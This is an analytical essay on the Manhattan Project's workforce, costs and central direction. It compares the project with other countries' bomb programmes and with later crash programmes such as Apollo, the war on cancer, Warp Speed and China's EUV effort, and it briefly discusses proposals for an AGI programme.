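The vast majority of workers did not know the project's purpose, according to the museum. When Bill Wilcox asked at his job interview what he would work on at Oak Ridge, the interviewer said only that it was secret. Glenn Seaborg, who led research on plutonium chemistry, told scientists he was recruiting that the work mattered more than the discovery of electricity and that he would explain once they arrived. James Forde, who washed test tubes in a laboratory at Columbia University, learned what he had been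 working on from a newspaper headline about the bomb. Among those who did know, some scientists later opposed using the bomb on a city.

### Why people left

The Manhattan District set up offices in August 1943 to interview people who were leaving, partly to learn their reasons and partly to talk them out of it. Its figures for three groups of workers show how much turnover varied:

| Workforce | Period | Monthly turnover | Resignations for each dismissal | Most common reason for resigning |
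|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanford construction | April–June 1944 | 20% | 3 | Illness (26%) |
| Oak Ridge construction | February–April 1944 | 17% | 2 | Moving elsewhere (25%) |
| Y-12 operation | January–March 1945 | 6.6% | 1.3 | Moving elsewhere (31%) |

At Hanford, dust caused a quarter of the illnesses that made people resign. Of those who resigned, 13 per cent blamed working conditions and 7 per cent blamed living conditions. Robert Bubenzer, a supervisor there, described heavy drinking, loneliness and barbed wire in a 1986 interview that Cindy Kelly quotes in reply to Wellerstein's article. He recalled that the camp separated men from women, including some married couples.

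"Moving elsewhere" covered motives including going home and joining a husband. Half of the women who resigned from Y-12 gave such a reason, compared with 17 per cent of the men. Most dismissals at all three workplaces were for absenteeism.

Few people said they were leaving because of wages (2 per cent at Hanford, 3 per cent among Oak Ridge's builders and 5 per cent at Y-12). But pay still mattered. In August 1943 DuPont cut the working week at Hanford from 58 hours to 48, against Groves's advice. This reduced overtime, and electricians and steamfitters began leaving in much greater numbers. In September Groves ordered a 54-hour week, after which turnover fell and recruitment improved.

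Secrecy made it harder to keep workers, because the District could not tell them how their work would help to win the war. It relied instead on attendance contests, general appeals to patriotism, and better shops, transport and entertainment. Strikes were a much smaller problem than turnover. By the end of 1946 the District had counted 51 stoppages on construction work, which took up 0.1 per cent of the available working time.

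### What it cost

The project spent about $2.19 billion by the end of 1946. This total comes from a monthly table by Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson, the official historians of the Atomic Energy Commission, which Groves's biographer Stan Norris reproduces in another reply to Wellerstein. Spending rose from $16 million in 1942 to $345 million in 1943 and $939 million in 1944, then fell to $610 million in 1945 and $281 million in 1946. The most expensive month was August 1944, at $111 million, two months after employment peaked. Spending through the end of August 1945 totalled about $1.75 billion, so a reasonable estimate for the cost of the wartime bombs is somewhat less than $2 billion.

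Early estimates were far too low. By the end of 1944 the project had spent $1.3 billion, compared with the $500 million Bush had itemised for Roosevelt two years earlier. *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (Stine, 2009), a comparison for the Congressional Research Service, gives an even lower original estimate of about $148 million for 1942 to 1944. The overspending met little resistance in Congress, where very few people knew about the project. Stine writes that in February 1944 congressional leaders gave the War Department what amounted to a "blank check" without knowing what the money was for.

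Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* divides spending to the end of 1945 by site, using Hewlett and Anderson's figures:

| Site or purpose | Cost (millions of dollars) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge | 1,188 | 63% |
| Hanford | 390 | 21% |
| Raw materials, mostly uranium | 103 | 5% |
| Los Alamos | 74 | 4% |
| Other research and development | 70 | 4% |
| Government overhead | 37 | 2% |
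| Heavy water plants | 27 | 1% |
| Total | 1,890 | 100% |

At Oak Ridge, the gaseous diffusion plant, K-25, cost $512 million and Y-12 cost $478 million, each more than all of Hanford. The thermal diffusion plant that Groves added in 1944 cost $16 million, less than 1 per cent of the project's total.

Hewlett and Anderson also separated spending on "plant" from spending on "operations". *The price of the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) calculates that plant took 73 per cent. Hewlett and Anderson did not define the terms, but Wellerstein takes plant to mean construction and other one-off costs, and operations to mean daily expenses such as wages and electricity. That reading fits K-25, where 89 per cent of the money went on plant, but the categories must have been loose, because Hewlett and Anderson also put 91 per cent of the research and development budget under plant.

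### How large a share of the economy?

The value of these sums in modern money depends on how they are converted. Stine converts $2.2 billion to $22 billion in 2008 dollars. Wellerstein converts a smaller total, $1.89 billion, to $30 billion in 2012 dollars, because he adjusts for production workers' wages instead of general prices. Measuring the spending as a share of national output avoids the choice of index, so it is more useful for later comparisons with spending on AI.

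The project's spending peaked in 1944 at $939 million, or 0.42 per cent of the United States' gross domestic product of about $224 billion. Stine also finds a peak of 0.4 per cent of gross domestic product, and 1 per cent of federal spending. Her result confirms the arithmetic, but it is not independent evidence of the cost, because she relied on Hewlett and Anderson's accounts too.

Wellerstein also arrives at 0.4 per cent, but his figure is the proportion of all Americans who worked on the project at some time during the war. The project employed about 0.2 per cent of the American labour force at its peak, and just under 1 per cent had worked on it by August 1945.

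The United States spent more on some conventional weapons than on the atomic bomb. Brookings estimates that the atomic project cost $20 billion up to August 1945, at 1996 prices, compared with $64 billion for tanks and $31.5 billion for conventional bombs, mines and grenades. The atomic figure excludes the $76 million that the Army Air Forces spent on modifying bombers to carry the new weapons and on training and supplying their crews.

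### A country turned into a factory

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr had doubted that anyone could make a bomb without an enormous industrial effort. After he saw Los Alamos and heard about the rest of the project, he reportedly reminded the physicist Edward Teller that he had said it would mean "turning the whole country into a factory", and added that the Americans had done just that. He was exaggerating greatly, since the project used less than 1 per cent of American output, but it was mainly an industrial effort, with 84 per cent of its money spent at the production sites at Oak Ridge and Hanford.

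Speaking to Congress in 1945, Oppenheimer criticised the tendency of scientists, himself included, to pretend that they had built the bomb with their own hands. Without scientists there would have been no bomb, he said, but "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb." The hundreds of thousands of workers in popular accounts included a few thousand scientists, but most were labourers, craftsmen and machine operators who built and ran factories.

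## Did central direction make the difference?

The Manhattan Project had one commander, but it also had about $2 billion, the support of the world's largest industrial economy and factories that no enemy could bomb. Its success alone therefore does not show how much the single command contributed. Better evidence comes from efforts that were organised differently, namely the American uranium work before the Army took over and the programmes of Britain, Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union.

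### The United States before the Army

After the discovery of fission, scientists asked the Army and Navy for research money and got none, according to the Department of Energy's *Committee on Uranium*. On 1 November 1939, Roosevelt's Advisory Committee on Uranium, chaired by Lyman Briggs, the head of the National Bureau of Standards, reported that atomic power and an atomic bomb were both possible. It recommended buying 4 tons of graphite and 50 tons of uranium oxide for experiments, and the first $6,000 went towards these materials, Smyth records. Three years later, Fermi's first reactor contained more than 350 tonnes of graphite, according to *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026).

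SHiPS Education's teaching resource *The Committee on Uranium, 1939* describes Briggs as a patient administrator, close to retirement, who felt no urgency about the work. Scientists outside the committee complained about the pace, and Gosling counts Lawrence among the most dissatisfied.

The United States already had a central committee for uranium during this slow start, and in 1941 that committee held the research back. The delay was therefore not simply a failure of distributed research, although university laboratories were doing most of the work.

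The cause was a British discovery. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, wrote a short memorandum on how a uranium bomb would work. They had time to think about fission partly because the British authorities barred them, as men from enemy countries, from secret radar work. They calculated that between 1 and 10 kilograms of pure uranium-235 might be enough for a bomb, according to *S-1 Executive Committee*, an encyclopedia article. Most physicists then assumed that a bomb would need many tons of uranium and would have to travel by ship. The essential step was to use fast neutrons, straight from fission, instead of slowing them down as a reactor does. Their figure for the critical mass was much too low, but the physics was right. The British government set up the MAUD Committee to follow up their work.

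American scientists attended some of the MAUD Committee's meetings, yet in May 1941 a review by a committee under the physicist Arthur Compton still described bombs that used slow neutrons. When the MAUD Committee finished its report that summer, the British sent it to Briggs and heard nothing. Mark Oliphant, a physicist from Birmingham, flew to the United States in August to find out why. He found that Briggs had put the British reports in his safe without showing them to his committee.

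Bush and Conant acted on the British findings once they had them. By early December, according to the Nuclear Museum, they had confirmed with Compton's help that a bomb was feasible in time for the war. After Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December, there was little doubt that large-scale work would follow. In a passage that the Nuclear Museum quotes, Conant argued for speed on the grounds that the Germans had started in 1939 with the same facts and might be as much as a year ahead, so "three months' delay might be fatal." He added that there would be less need for haste if the military thought a dozen or two bombs would merely supplement its other weapons.

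By the time Groves took command, American civilians had already accepted that a bomb was possible, decided to hurry and drawn up the list of production methods. The Army contributed the ability to build. Spending then rose more than twentyfold between 1942 and 1943, so comparing the years before and after Army control also means comparing a research budget with a construction budget.

Popp and colleagues note that small groups did most of the early work on their own initiative between 1939 and 1942, and suggest that a well-funded central programme might have needed much less time. Their evidence is that Frisch and Peierls apparently took only a few days to write their memorandum. The same example also supports the opposite view, because nobody had asked them to write it, and an official assigning tasks in early 1940 would have had little reason to choose them.

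### Germany

Germany moved first, when the physicist Abraham Esau gathered a group of scientists, the first "Uranium Club", in April 1939. The Army Ordnance Office took over the work when war began that September. Literary Hub's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb* dates the first meeting under the Army to 16 September. The Army chose Kurt Diebner, a physicist who held the lowest civil-service rank open to academics, to lead the work.

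He did not control all German research. The encyclopedia article *German nuclear program during World War II* quotes an Allied assessment which found that the effort lacked "overall direction, unity of purpose and coordination". Army Ordnance, the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Physics and the Post Office each had a group, and these groups quarrelled over materials and were reluctant to share information. The Post Office's work soon petered out, and the other two groups came under one authority in 1942.

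These divisions probably did some harm, but the whole German programme was tiny. Popp and colleagues cite an estimate of 10 million marks for its wartime budget, or about $4 million at the 1940 exchange rate. The electricity for the Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge alone cost nearly twice that. German industry produced 13.7 tonnes of uranium metal during the war, so even if the German groups had pooled all of it, they could not have filled the pilot reactor at Oak Ridge, which held 100 tonnes.

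German and American reactor research was roughly level until the middle of 1942. In about May, Werner Heisenberg, the German programme's leading theorist, and Robert Döpel measured an increase in neutrons in an experimental reactor in Leipzig. Fermi's group in Chicago reached the same stage a month or two later. Neither reactor could sustain a chain reaction. The Leipzig experiment used 570 kilograms of uranium and 140 kilograms of heavy water, while Fermi's used 32 tonnes of graphite. After that, only the Americans increased their supplies enormously.

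By then the German Army had lost interest. In December 1941, with the war in Russia going badly, the order came to stop research that would not produce results in time for the war. Army Ordnance reviewed the uranium work in February 1942 and handed it to the civilian Reich Research Council. In June, Albert Speer, the munitions minister, concluded that a bomb was not worth attempting. According to Popp and colleagues, he started the programme to build the V-2 rocket only after that.

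The V-2 is evidence that the German state could direct money, factories and captive labour at a single large project, though it chose to build a rocket rather than an atomic bomb. The V-2 cost about 2 billion marks, which Popp and colleagues consider roughly as heavy a burden on the German economy as the Manhattan Project's $2 billion was on the American one. The programme used some 60,000 concentration camp prisoners and forced labourers, a third of whom died, and factories came to produce more than 600 rockets a month.

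Scientific judgement also differed. Popp and colleagues think the greatest obstacle to a German bomb was the lack of anything like the Frisch–Peierls memorandum. In a 42-page report on reactors, Heisenberg wrote half a page about the explosive. German scientists learned from an American paper in June 1940 that a reactor would produce a new element that might be useful in a bomb, but by February 1942 they had done no work on the element.

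Some of the German programme's choices were more centralised than the American ones, even though Germany had several rival groups. In May 1940 Army Ordnance chose heavy water over graphite as the moderator, after measurements had shown that German graphite absorbed too many neutrons. Popp and colleagues defend the decision because the graphite really was impure, but it left German reactors dependent on one scarce material, most of it from a single plant in occupied Norway. The United States paid for work on both moderators under a single authority.

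Historians disagree about whether Germany had a bomb programme at all. Walker (1990), in *Heisenberg, Goudsmit and the German Atomic Bomb*, argued that it did, and that the scientists knew what they were doing. Popp and colleagues answer that Germany never started a bomb programme, so it could not have failed at one. In later work, which they quote, Walker wrote that whether the scientists tried to build a bomb depends on what "try" means. The scientists worked with the resources they had, but the state never made the industrial effort needed to build one. The disagreement has limited bearing on the question of central direction, because both sides accept that Germany never made that effort.

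Even with a centrally directed programme, Germany would have been unlikely to succeed. Popp and colleagues estimate that uranium separation was beyond the country's wartime means. Oak Ridge was using almost 1 per cent of American electricity by the end of the war. The same demand would have taken about 3 per cent of Germany's supply, at plants that Allied bombers could find. Popp and colleagues think Germany might have built a few plutonium bombs by 1944 if it had begun a coordinated programme by about mid-1940 and put much of it underground. But in mid-1940 Germany had just defeated France and did not seem to need a bomb.

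### Japan and the Soviet Union

Japan's army and navy ran separate bomb projects. Yoshio Nishina led the army's from the Riken research institute in Tokyo, where his group tried to separate uranium-235 by thermal diffusion. Bunsaku Arakatsu led the navy's from Kyoto and planned to use centrifuges. Japan had good physicists and, in 1939, two working cyclotrons, while Germany had only one very small machine. Neither group separated a useful quantity of uranium-235, and an American air raid in April 1945 destroyed Nishina's apparatus. According to the CERN Courier, scientists at Los Alamos took it for granted by 1944 that Japan lacked the resources to make a bomb. Merging the two groups would have avoided some duplicated work but would not have supplied the uranium ore, electricity and industrial equipment that Japan lacked.

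The Soviet programme is the closest parallel to the American one. During the war it was a modest research effort under the physicist Igor Kurchatov, in a country fighting for survival. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin put a special committee in charge, led by his security chief, Lavrentiy Beria. Beria could command ministries, mines, construction organisations and prison labour, and the work eventually occupied hundreds of thousands of people. The first Soviet reactor started up in December 1946, and the first bomb test followed in August 1949, four years after the committee began work.

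That was fast for a country that had lost much of its industry to the German invasion. But the Soviet leaders knew from Hiroshima that a bomb would work, and spies had given their scientists a detailed description of the American plutonium design, which they copied. Unlike Bush, Beria did not have to persuade anyone to spend money that might be wasted. The Soviet project therefore shows that central direction could quickly reproduce a known result, which is easier than producing it for the first time.

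| Programme | Organisation | Scale | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1939–1941 | A central advisory committee; independent university laboratories | Small grants | Promising research, but no decision to build |
| Britain, 1940–1941 | A government committee coordinating university groups | Small | Showed that a bomb was feasible; later joined the American project |
| United States, 1942–1945 | One authority directing companies and universities | About $2 billion | Bombs in 1945 |
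| Germany, 1939–1945 | Several groups, partly unified in 1942 | About 10 million marks | No working reactor |
| Japan, 1940s | Separate army and navy groups | Small | No useful enrichment |
| Soviet Union, 1945–1949 | One special committee over ministries and laboratories | Hundreds of thousands of workers | A bomb test in 1949 |

### Trying and not trying

Both programmes that produced a bomb in the 1940s had central direction and enormous resources. The small programmes did not produce one, whether they were run by one committee or several rival agencies. No country paid for two or more independent bomb projects on an industrial scale, so we cannot separate the effect of central direction from the effect of money.

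Several other things changed at the same time. The United States had spare industrial capacity and was safe from bombing, and by 1942 its leaders had a sound estimate of what a bomb required. Britain had a sound estimate first but lacked both the spare capacity and the safety. Germany had a large industry, but it was under attack and its scientists had not worked out how a bomb would function. With so few cases and so many differences between them, nobody can calculate how much each cause contributed to the success.

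Before 1942 hardly anyone was paying for a serious attempt at a bomb. The Manhattan Project therefore shows how much difference a serious attempt made, but not whether one centrally directed project was better than several. If Congress had given $1 billion each to two competing organisations, they might have been slower or faster than Groves, and the wartime record is not enough to determine which.

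The objection is largely right, although it can be overstated. Groves depended on the results of research done in several countries before the Army arrived. Evidence from the war itself on whether one project is better than several is mixed. The Navy's independent work on thermal diffusion preserved a method that the main project had rejected and later needed, but the German groups wasted effort competing for scarce materials. Independence therefore seems to have helped when it was unclear which method would work, but hurt when several groups needed the same limited supplies.

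The decision to try also depended on the mistaken belief that Germany had a crash programme to build a bomb. Peierls studied German scientific journals during the first years of the war and concluded that it did not, partly because well-known physicists were still publishing on other subjects. A cautious intelligence officer could not rely on that, since the articles might have been a deception. The American project continued even after Allied intelligence established in 1944 that Germany had no such programme.

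### The argument over planned science in 1945

Within days of Hiroshima, people were drawing general lessons about research from the bomb. A *New York Times* editorial that August argued that the bomb proved scientific research should be planned. In Britain, a *Spectator* article from the same time, which Peter Hoskin later reprinted, credited scientists and the statesmen who had "planned a colossal combined research organisation".

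JTA's *Germany Lost Race for Atomic Bomb Because of Anti-Jewish Policy* collected American press comment that instead credited the scientists whom Hitler and Mussolini had driven into exile. The *New York Times* made this point, and also thanked the air forces that had bombed German laboratories. Neither explanation has much to do with planning in the United States. Several of the exiles had started work on fission well before Groves was appointed.

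Two of the men who had run American wartime research defended freedom for scientists. Bush had just sent the President a plan for peacetime research, *Science The Endless Frontier* (1945), which includes a section on why freedom of inquiry must be preserved. Conant wrote to the *New York Times* in August. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Conant Asks Subsidies For Scientific Studies*, he recommended first choosing exceptional people and supporting them generously, in both pure and applied science. He would then leave pure scientists "to direct themselves", but in applied science keep "their aim on the target chosen." He warned that research with a fixed target leaves little time for side-tracks like those that had led to penicillin.

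Oppenheimer testified to senators that the war work "was not science" but a "frantic and rather ruthless exploitation of the known", as reported in Time's *Terribly More Terrible*. He later wrote that the decisive physics had come "straight out of our laboratories and our journals", a remark quoted in Time's *Expiation*. On this view, central direction had used up knowledge that free research had built up earlier.

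Many of the project's scientists wanted to leave the system. Samuel Allison, who had helped to direct the Trinity test, said in September 1945 that they were trying desperately "to return to free research", according to the newspaper report *Scientists Horrified*. But some physicists had also learned to value large budgets. Philip Morrison, another project physicist, thought the war had taught his colleagues how much more they could do with good support, according to an account reproduced by the Los Alamos Study Group. Their field now needed machines that no university could afford. These physicists could want public money and still object to officials choosing their research problems.

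The chemist Michael Polanyi made the most developed case against planning. He had been arguing since before the war with the British physicist J. D. Bernal, who wanted society to plan research around its needs. Polanyi replied that scientists coordinate themselves by choosing problems in light of what others have published and changing course when new results appear. In a 1962 essay, *The Republic of Science*, he compared this to many helpers assembling a jigsaw puzzle. Helpers who work in sight of one another can respond whenever somebody fits a new piece, whereas the speed of a group that waits for a director's orders is limited by how fast the director can think.

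In January 1945 Polanyi and the philosopher Bertrand Russell were asked on a BBC programme what practical use Einstein's theory of relativity might have, and neither could think of any. A few months later the first atomic bomb converted mass into energy as the theory predicts. Polanyi reasoned that if two well-informed people could not foresee an application that was already almost complete, no planner forty years earlier could have commissioned the theory for its uses.

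Friedrich Hayek made a related argument about whole economies in "The Use of Knowledge in Society", published in September 1945. He was answering economists such as Oskar Lange, who believed that central planners could match the results of a market. Hayek objected that much useful knowledge consists of local and temporary facts, such as which machine is idle or which supplier has stock, and that no central office can gather these facts before they change. He argued that prices make gathering them unnecessary. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and users economise on it without needing to know what caused the shortage.

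Neither argument rules out the Manhattan Project's success. Polanyi was defending pure science, and the history of fission up to 1940 fits his description well, with researchers in Berlin, Stockholm, Copenhagen, Paris, New York and Birmingham building on one another's results with nobody in charge. Hayek's argument applies to an economy in which millions of people want different things, whereas Groves had a single goal. The government had already suspended the market for the materials he needed. Priority ratings could replace prices because a few officials had agreed to put his most urgent orders first, which they could not have done for every programme.

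Hayek's point about local knowledge did hold inside the project. DuPont's engineers added the spare fuel channels at Hanford because of their own experience, not because Groves ordered them to.

### Why the bomb suited central direction

By the end of 1942, the bomb project had become unusually well suited to central direction. The goal was fixed, and it would be obvious whether a test had succeeded. The basic physics was known, and the remaining choice was among a few production methods. The government was the only possible customer, so no company would have built the plants in the hope of selling their output.

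The plants were also hard to divide among competitors. A gaseous diffusion plant was useless until it was complete, so splitting the budget in two might have left two unfinished plants that produced nothing. Competing projects would also have needed the same pumps, electricity and scarce engineers. Problems at one site affected the others, as when the plutonium gun design failed, so somebody had to be able to move money and people in response.

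These conditions did not exist in 1939. Nobody knew whether a bomb could work or how much uranium it would need, so a general with a construction budget would have had no design to build. The people who answered those questions worked in several countries and mostly chose their own problems. A strong central authority might have supported them sooner, but it might also have left the most important report in a safe, as Briggs did.

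Central direction did not give Groves much foresight either. Oak Ridge cost three times as much as Hanford, but by the end of 1945 it had enriched enough uranium for only three or four bombs. Popp and colleagues calculate that Hanford could by then produce enough plutonium for a new bomb about every ten days. Plutonium turned out to be by far the better investment, but in 1942 nobody knew whether the reactors would work at full scale. Groves had enough money and authority to build both kinds of plant, so he did not have to guess correctly.

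## What happened when other goals got a crash programme?

One success is weak evidence of how often a method works. People who call for a new Manhattan Project have the original in mind because it succeeded, and failed programmes are less memorable. If governments had started twenty crash programmes and only four had worked, most people might know of only those four.

In *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, Levin and Maas (2020) ask whether a crash programme could one day produce AGI. They name five projects as the closest precedents: the Manhattan Project, the Apollo Moon landings, the Human Genome Project, an observatory for gravitational waves and CERN's largest particle collider. Large-scale engineering completed all five, and they see no compelling reason to expect AGI to be different. But a better sample would also include programmes that missed their targets. For example, the United States began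 building a larger collider than CERN's, but Congress cancelled it in 1993 after about $2 billion had been spent.

### Apollo

In May 1961 President John F. Kennedy asked Congress to commit the country to landing a man on the Moon and bringing him back safely before the end of the decade. At the time, American astronauts had spent a total of fifteen minutes in space. But the principles of spaceflight were well known, and most of the remaining problems were engineering problems, such as building a much larger rocket and joining two spacecraft in orbit.

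NASA ran the Apollo programme and was its only customer. Its engineers compared three ways of reaching the Moon: flying there directly in one enormous rocket, assembling a ship in Earth orbit, or sending a small lander down from a ship in lunar orbit. They chose the third in July 1962 and built only that. NASA could compare most of its options by calculation, whereas Groves had to build rival plants to find out which would work.

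Apollo cost about $25 billion. Levin and Maas put its peak spending at about 0.4 per cent of gross domestic product, the same share as the Manhattan Project's. The first Moon landing took place in July 1969, five months before the deadline, despite a fire in 1967 that killed three astronauts and delayed crewed flights by more than a year.

The Soviet Union had the same goal but divided the work among design bureaus whose leaders were rivals. Its Moon rocket failed on all four test launches. This is some evidence for central direction, although the Soviet Union also committed itself later, in 1964, and its programme had less money.

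### The war on cancer

In January 1971, President Richard Nixon said the kind of effort that "split the atom and took man to the moon" should be turned against cancer. That December he signed a law authorising about $1.6 billion over three years. Some campaigners hoped for a cure by 1976, the country's 200th anniversary.

Biologists did not yet know what makes a cell cancerous. One large government programme was looking for viruses that cause human cancers, but viruses turned out to cause only a minority of them. In 1976 Michael Bishop and Harold Varmus showed that a cancer gene carried by a chicken virus had come from a normal chicken gene. Their discovery helped explain how cancers begin and gave researchers a starting point, but a cure was still a long way off.

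Politicians also wanted to manage the research more tightly. In *Technology policy and global warming*, an essay for the British innovation foundation Nesta, Mowery, Nelson and Martin describe how Congress pressed officials to use contracts, which specify results and dates, instead of grants for open-ended research. Some supporters wanted a separate cancer authority that would report directly to the White House, but Congress left the National Cancer Institute within the National Institutes of Health, the government's main medical research agency.

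The programme did not produce a general cure for cancer. The age-adjusted American cancer death rate rose until 1991 and has since fallen by about a third, partly because fewer people smoke. Wellerstein writes in the Federation of American Scientists' *We Don’t Need Another Manhattan Project* that it may be unfair to call the programme a failure, since doctors can now treat many cancers and researchers learned a great deal. That is a reasonable defence of long-term cancer research, but this was a crash programme with a deadline, which it missed by decades.

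### Two programmes for machine intelligence

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year effort to build computers that could reason from stored knowledge and converse in ordinary language. Its researchers chose one main approach, which was to write programs as sets of logical rules and run them on many processors at once. The project had its own institute, staff on loan from Japanese computer companies and about $400 million.

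The institute built fast machines for running logic programs, but they could not converse as people do, and companies had little use for them because cheaper, mass-produced computers were improving quickly. In 1992 the ministry offered the project's software free to anyone who wanted it.

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, started its Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983, partly because American officials feared that Japan would take the lead in computing. It planned a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system for managing naval battles. Levin and Maas say that DARPA spent about $100 million a year until 1993 in pursuit of what people would now call AGI. This overstates the programme's aim, which was to build three particular military systems, though these needed vision, speech and reasoning far beyond what computers could then do. The vehicle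 was eventually able to follow a road slowly, but shadows caused it to make errors. The programme also funded useful work on computer hardware.

According to Levin and Maas, DARPA had a very primitive understanding of what its goal required and wrongly believed that a large engineering effort could reach it. The same was true in Japan, although Japan concentrated its money on one institute and one method, while DARPA gave contracts to many universities and companies. Nobody knew how to make a machine understand language or recognise what it saw, and neither arrangement could make up for that. Most of the later progress came from neural networks, which learn from large amounts of data, running on far faster computers. Neither programme had relied mainly on neural networks.

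### The Human Genome Project and Celera

The Human Genome Project began in 1990 with a plan to read the roughly three billion chemical letters of human DNA by 2005, for about $3 billion. The American government led it, with partners in Britain and several other countries. The biochemist Frederick Sanger had published a workable method for reading DNA in 1977, so the main task was to make the process faster and cheaper. Laboratories could also divide the genome among themselves.

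In 1998 a new company, Celera, announced that it would sequence the human genome in three years for about a tenth of the public project's cost. The public laboratories were mapping large segments of DNA before reading each one. Celera planned to break up the entire genome, read the fragments and use computers to work out their order. Within months the public project brought its completion date forward to 2003 and promised a draft before then. The two sides announced their drafts together in June 2000, and the public project declared its sequence complete in April 2003. About 8 per cent of the genome was still missing, mostly long repetitive stretches that other researchers finished in 2022.

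The timing suggests that competition sped up the work, but a sister company of Celera began selling faster sequencing machines at about the same time, and both sides bought them. Celera was also only partly independent, because it used the data that public laboratories released every day. The two sides later argued over whether its method would have worked without that data.

The public project was also not much of a crash programme for most of its duration. Levin and Maas calculate that it spent $400 million a year in 2020 dollars, far less than the largest technology companies spend on research.

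### Operation Warp Speed

The American government launched Operation Warp Speed in May 2020 to obtain 300 million doses of a Covid-19 vaccine, with the first available by January 2021. The mumps vaccine, the fastest developed until then, had taken about four years. But researchers had a head start, because work on related coronaviruses had shown them which surface protein to target, and Chinese scientists had published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020.

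The programme resembled the Manhattan Project in several ways. A general, Gustave Perna, ran it with Moncef Slaoui, a scientist from the drug industry. They backed two vaccines of each of three types because nobody knew which would work. The government paid companies to manufacture doses before trials had finished, accepting that it might have to throw them away. It also used priority ratings to get scarce supplies to the manufacturers. The programme eventually cost about $18 billion.

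Regulators authorised the first two vaccines in December 2020, about eleven months after the virus's genetic sequence was published. Both were messenger RNA vaccines, a type no regulator had licensed before. A third vaccine from the six followed in February. Distribution went less well. Officials had hoped to vaccinate 20 million people in December, but fewer than 3 million had received a dose by the end of the year.

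Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech developed the first vaccine without American development money, so the government cannot take all the credit for it. They did have a large advance order, which guaranteed a buyer if the vaccine worked, but they still bore the risk that it would fail.

### China's chip-making machines

The most recent programme to be compared to the Manhattan Project is still unfinished. Chip factories print circuits on silicon with light, and shorter wavelengths allow finer patterns. According to Kwang and Lee's *Can China’s chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?*, the common deep ultraviolet (DUV) method uses light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres, while the newer extreme ultraviolet (EUV) method uses 13.5 nanometres. Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines for sale, and export restrictions have kept it from selling any to China.

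Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025) reports that in December 2025 two people with knowledge of a secret Chinese project described it as China's version of the Manhattan Project. A team of former ASML engineers had completed a prototype EUV machine in Shenzhen early that year. It generated EUV light but had not produced working chips. The state runs the project, and the electronics company Huawei coordinates thousands of engineers at companies and research institutes. Some recruits received false names, and Huawei keeps its teams from knowing what the others are working on.

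The Soviet bomb is the closer wartime parallel, because the Chinese engineers are copying something they know can work. They also have parts from older ASML machines. The government wants working chips by 2028, though people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic. ASML took eighteen years to go from its first prototype, in 2001, to chips on the market. Even if China took until 2030, it would have gone from prototype to working chips in less than a third of that time.

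In August 2026, *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) still described an EUV prototype that had made no chips. That autumn a Chinese start-up, Langdao Silex, exhibited an EUV light source. The Russian report *Китай впервые показал прототип собственного источника EUV-излучения для передовой литографии* (2026) gives its power as just over 15 watts, whereas commercial machines need hundreds. Specialists interviewed for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can develop a viable EUV machine within ten years, and one suspects that such announcements are partly meant to persuade Washington to lift its restrictions. But the start-up's figures do not show how well the secret Shenzhen machine performs. In November, *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (IO+, 2026) still called ASML the world's only supplier of EUV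 machines.

China is pursuing several approaches to making advanced chips. World Journal's *打破壟斷？* reports that Huawei-backed SiCarrier is also developing the kind of light source that ASML uses, having earlier announced a different kind. A third company, EUVIC Optics, plans to use solid-state lasers instead of the usual carbon dioxide ones. It raised about $7 million in November, according to *На пути к передовому китайскому литографу* (2026). Huawei is also trying to get more out of chips made with DUV machines by shortening signal paths, according to *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026).

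Progress with the older technology shows how far a prototype is from industrial production. Potkin reports in *Exclusive-China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says* that China has begun producing its own advanced DUV machines, with about five planned for 2026. James compares that number with ASML's 130 a year. An atomic bomb had to work only once, whereas bank analysts quoted by Potkin point out that chipmakers need machines that stay accurate and reliable over thousands of production runs.

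### The programmes compared

| Programme | Target | Science at the start | Customer | Money | Routes and rivals | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo, from 1961 | Moon landing and return by the end of 1969 | Principles known | NASA | About $25 billion | One route from 1962; Soviet rival | Met |
| War on cancer, from 1971 | A cure, which some hoped for by 1976 | Causes mostly unknown | Patients, doctors and insurers | $1.6 billion authorised for three years | Many research projects | Missed |
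| Fifth Generation, 1982–1992 | Computers that reason and converse | Poorly understood | Computer buyers | About $400 million | One main approach; American rival | Missed |
| Strategic Computing, 1983–1993 | Three intelligent military systems | Poorly understood | US armed forces | About $1 billion | Several approaches; Japanese rival | Mostly missed |
| Human Genome Project, 1990–2003 | Human DNA sequence by 2005 | Method known but slow | Governments and a charity paid; many researchers used it | About $3 billion | Two methods from 1998; Celera as rival | Met early, with gaps |
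| Operation Warp Speed, from 2020 | First vaccine doses by January 2021 | Virus's main target known | US government | About $18 billion | Six vaccines of three types | Met; vaccinations began slowly |
| Chinese EUV, prototype in 2025 | Working chips by 2028 | Known to work; details secret | State sponsor; chipmakers as users | Undisclosed | Several light sources; ASML far ahead | No chips reported by late 2026 |

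### Technologies that many people must buy

A programme can reach its technical target and still fail if nobody wants the product. Mowery, Nelson and Martin (2010) based their argument in *Technology policy and global warming* on this point. They thought politicians and scientists were wrong to call for a Manhattan Project or an Apollo programme against climate change. Richard Nelson, an economist, had used the Manhattan Project in 1959 to defend parallel research.

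In both earlier projects, the government developed a technology for its own use, so the job was largely done once the device worked. With clean energy, much of the job remains at that point. Power companies, drivers and farmers around the world have to buy the new equipment, usually to replace something cheaper and more familiar. The first versions tend to be expensive and unreliable, as the computers of the 1950s were. They improve as people use them and manufacturers learn what goes wrong, which brings more buyers and further improvement. A programme that stops at a prototype misses most of this process.

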